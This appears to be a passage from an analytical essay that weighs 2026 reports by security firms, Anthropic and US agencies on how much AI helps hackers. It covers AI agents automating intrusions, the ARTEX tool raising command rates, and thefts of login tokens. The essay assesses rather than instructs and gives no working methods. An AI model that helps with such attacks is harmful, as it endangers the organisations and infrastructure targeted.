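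If the Talos finding holds for industrial systems, the agencies' claim is plausible but limited. Talos saw beginners manage tasks like getting a working script. Causing a particular failure in a particular plant takes more knowledge, as Proctor's remark about learning a plant's normal behaviour suggests. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a May attack in which hackers programmed an Israeli industrial refrigeration system to fail. They needed to understand both Windows code and the physics of refrigerants. Recorded Future found no direct evidence that they had used AI, so the case can't show that AI supplied that knowledge.

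The company nevertheless concluded that AI lowers the expertise needed to target industrial systems because it speeds up research. It cited another security firm, CloudSEK, which said an attacker could get a list of accessible US industrial devices with known default passwords in under five minutes. The attacker would still have to break into the devices, and the five-minute figure means little without a comparison to the same search using ordinary tools.

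Recorded Future concluded more broadly that AI had very likely accelerated Iran's existing abilities in 2026 rather than created new ones. Its analysts drew on security companies' reports, social media, Iranian state messaging and activists' investigations, and acknowledged that Iran's internet blackouts had left large gaps. Some of the reports came from Google and OpenAI, so Recorded Future's conclusion is only partly independent of theirs. In another, the security firm HarfangLab found many traces of AI in malware from a campaign against Iranian activists and human rights groups, but also a "lack of deep technical understanding" that AI hadn't made up for.

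Anthropic went much further in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that Otto covered. Anthropic wrote that AI is collapsing the "labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. A hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

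Anthropic defined uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. By that definition, a state-backed group that just works faster has received uplift. The espionage operator, whom Anthropic linked to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, was presumably capable already, and the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for large data thefts. The hacktivist and the Chinese undergraduates are better tests of whether small actors can now do what states do. The undergraduates' work produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month, which is impressive if most of them were real.

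Otto wrote that the Russian-aligned campaign had "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure also included organisations that appeared in the hackers' planning and reconnaissance, so there may have been fewer actual victims. Anthropic did document serious thefts, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency.

Talos and Anthropic disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic wrote about labour and tools, which AI can readily supply, while the hackers in the Talos logs often lacked the judgement to use them well. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases, whereas Talos took what hackers had left exposed, so I expect Talos's cases to be closer to everyday misuse.

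Another, broader Anthropic study examined 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The company's staff counted 13,873 actions, covering all 14 categories in a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. This is good evidence that hackers try to use AI at every stage of an attack, but the count can't show how many of those actions they would have managed without AI.

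### How much faster the attacks are

The evidence on speed is stronger. In the 15 years that CrowdStrike has tracked hackers typing commands by hand, they have typically entered up to 40 an hour. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work against hackers, told Kapko that the rate could exceed 1,500 an hour with ARTEX, the AI pentesting tool that Vapor Panda used. The group paired ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial LLM, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

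That is a more than 37-fold increase, and unlike the PLC alert, it comes with a baseline. But it measures activity, which doesn't necessarily mean success, since an AI agent can issue hundreds of useless commands where an expert would need three.

The number of victims is less certain than CyberScoop's headline figure of 140 compromised targets suggests. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets were confirmed victims or ones it believed, with moderate confidence, the hackers had broken into. Cornelißen (2026), in *ARTEX*, a German account of the company's report, says CrowdStrike had confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine organisations. The two figures are compatible, but nine is the firmer one. The case for calling Vapor Panda's gains uplift depends on the group having broken into far more places than it could have by hand, so the case is weaker if many of the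 140 were false alarms.

Meyers said only the speed and scale of the attacks were new. Cornelißen likewise reports that ARTEX was probably used to gain more access in less time, not to pursue a new mission.

Criminals have moved quickly too. In one theft that Anthropic attributed to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another intrusion went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic gave no typical times for the same work without AI, so it is unclear how much AI sped up these attacks.

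Such attacks also seem to be getting more common. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by hackers using AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was quite over. Some of that rise may come from investigators looking harder, but in November, Johnson wrote, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a "marked" increase across sectors. It warned that the attacks were fast and cheap, and that hackers were increasingly delegating the work to machines.

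Reducing the effort each attack takes matters even if the methods are old. A group that can try 200 targets instead of 20 will find more that lack basic protections, such as an exposed PLC with a default password.

### Other official warnings

Starks's September stories contain more warnings but little new evidence about particular attacks. In Starks's report on the FBI, Jason Bilnoski said the wave of AI-enabled attacks hadn't yet crested. His colleague Colleen Ferranti said organisations now had to install software fixes continuously instead of once a quarter. That advice is awkward for factories and water plants, where an update can interrupt production, and the agencies that issued the PLC alert told owners to test updates before installing them. The FBI also planned to put a specialist in industrial control systems in every field office.

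The next day Starks quoted CISA director Nick Andersen, who warned that neglect of security fundamentals required very significant changes in quick succession. Andersen, Bilnoski and Cairncross all put much of the blame on old weaknesses. They are well placed to know what investigators keep finding after breaches, and their agreement supports the view that AI is mostly helping hackers exploit familiar problems. But all three worked for the same administration, so their views weren't independent.

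The government also wanted to use AI for defence, which the PLC alert left out. At the end of September, Starks (2026) reported in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* that officials were working with operators to deploy AI models across vital sectors as quickly as possible. Cairncross told company heads to find out which AI agents were running on their systems and what those agents had permission to do. He also wanted incentives for replacing ageing equipment, which he called less "sexy". Replacement would probably help a plant with an old controller on the open internet more than a new AI model would.

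Otto reported that by December, Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued alerts alongside CISA's similar guidance on AI hacking tools. On 5 December the FBI said that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement worldwide since at least October. Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the culprits or the agencies affected. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some on critical infrastructure.
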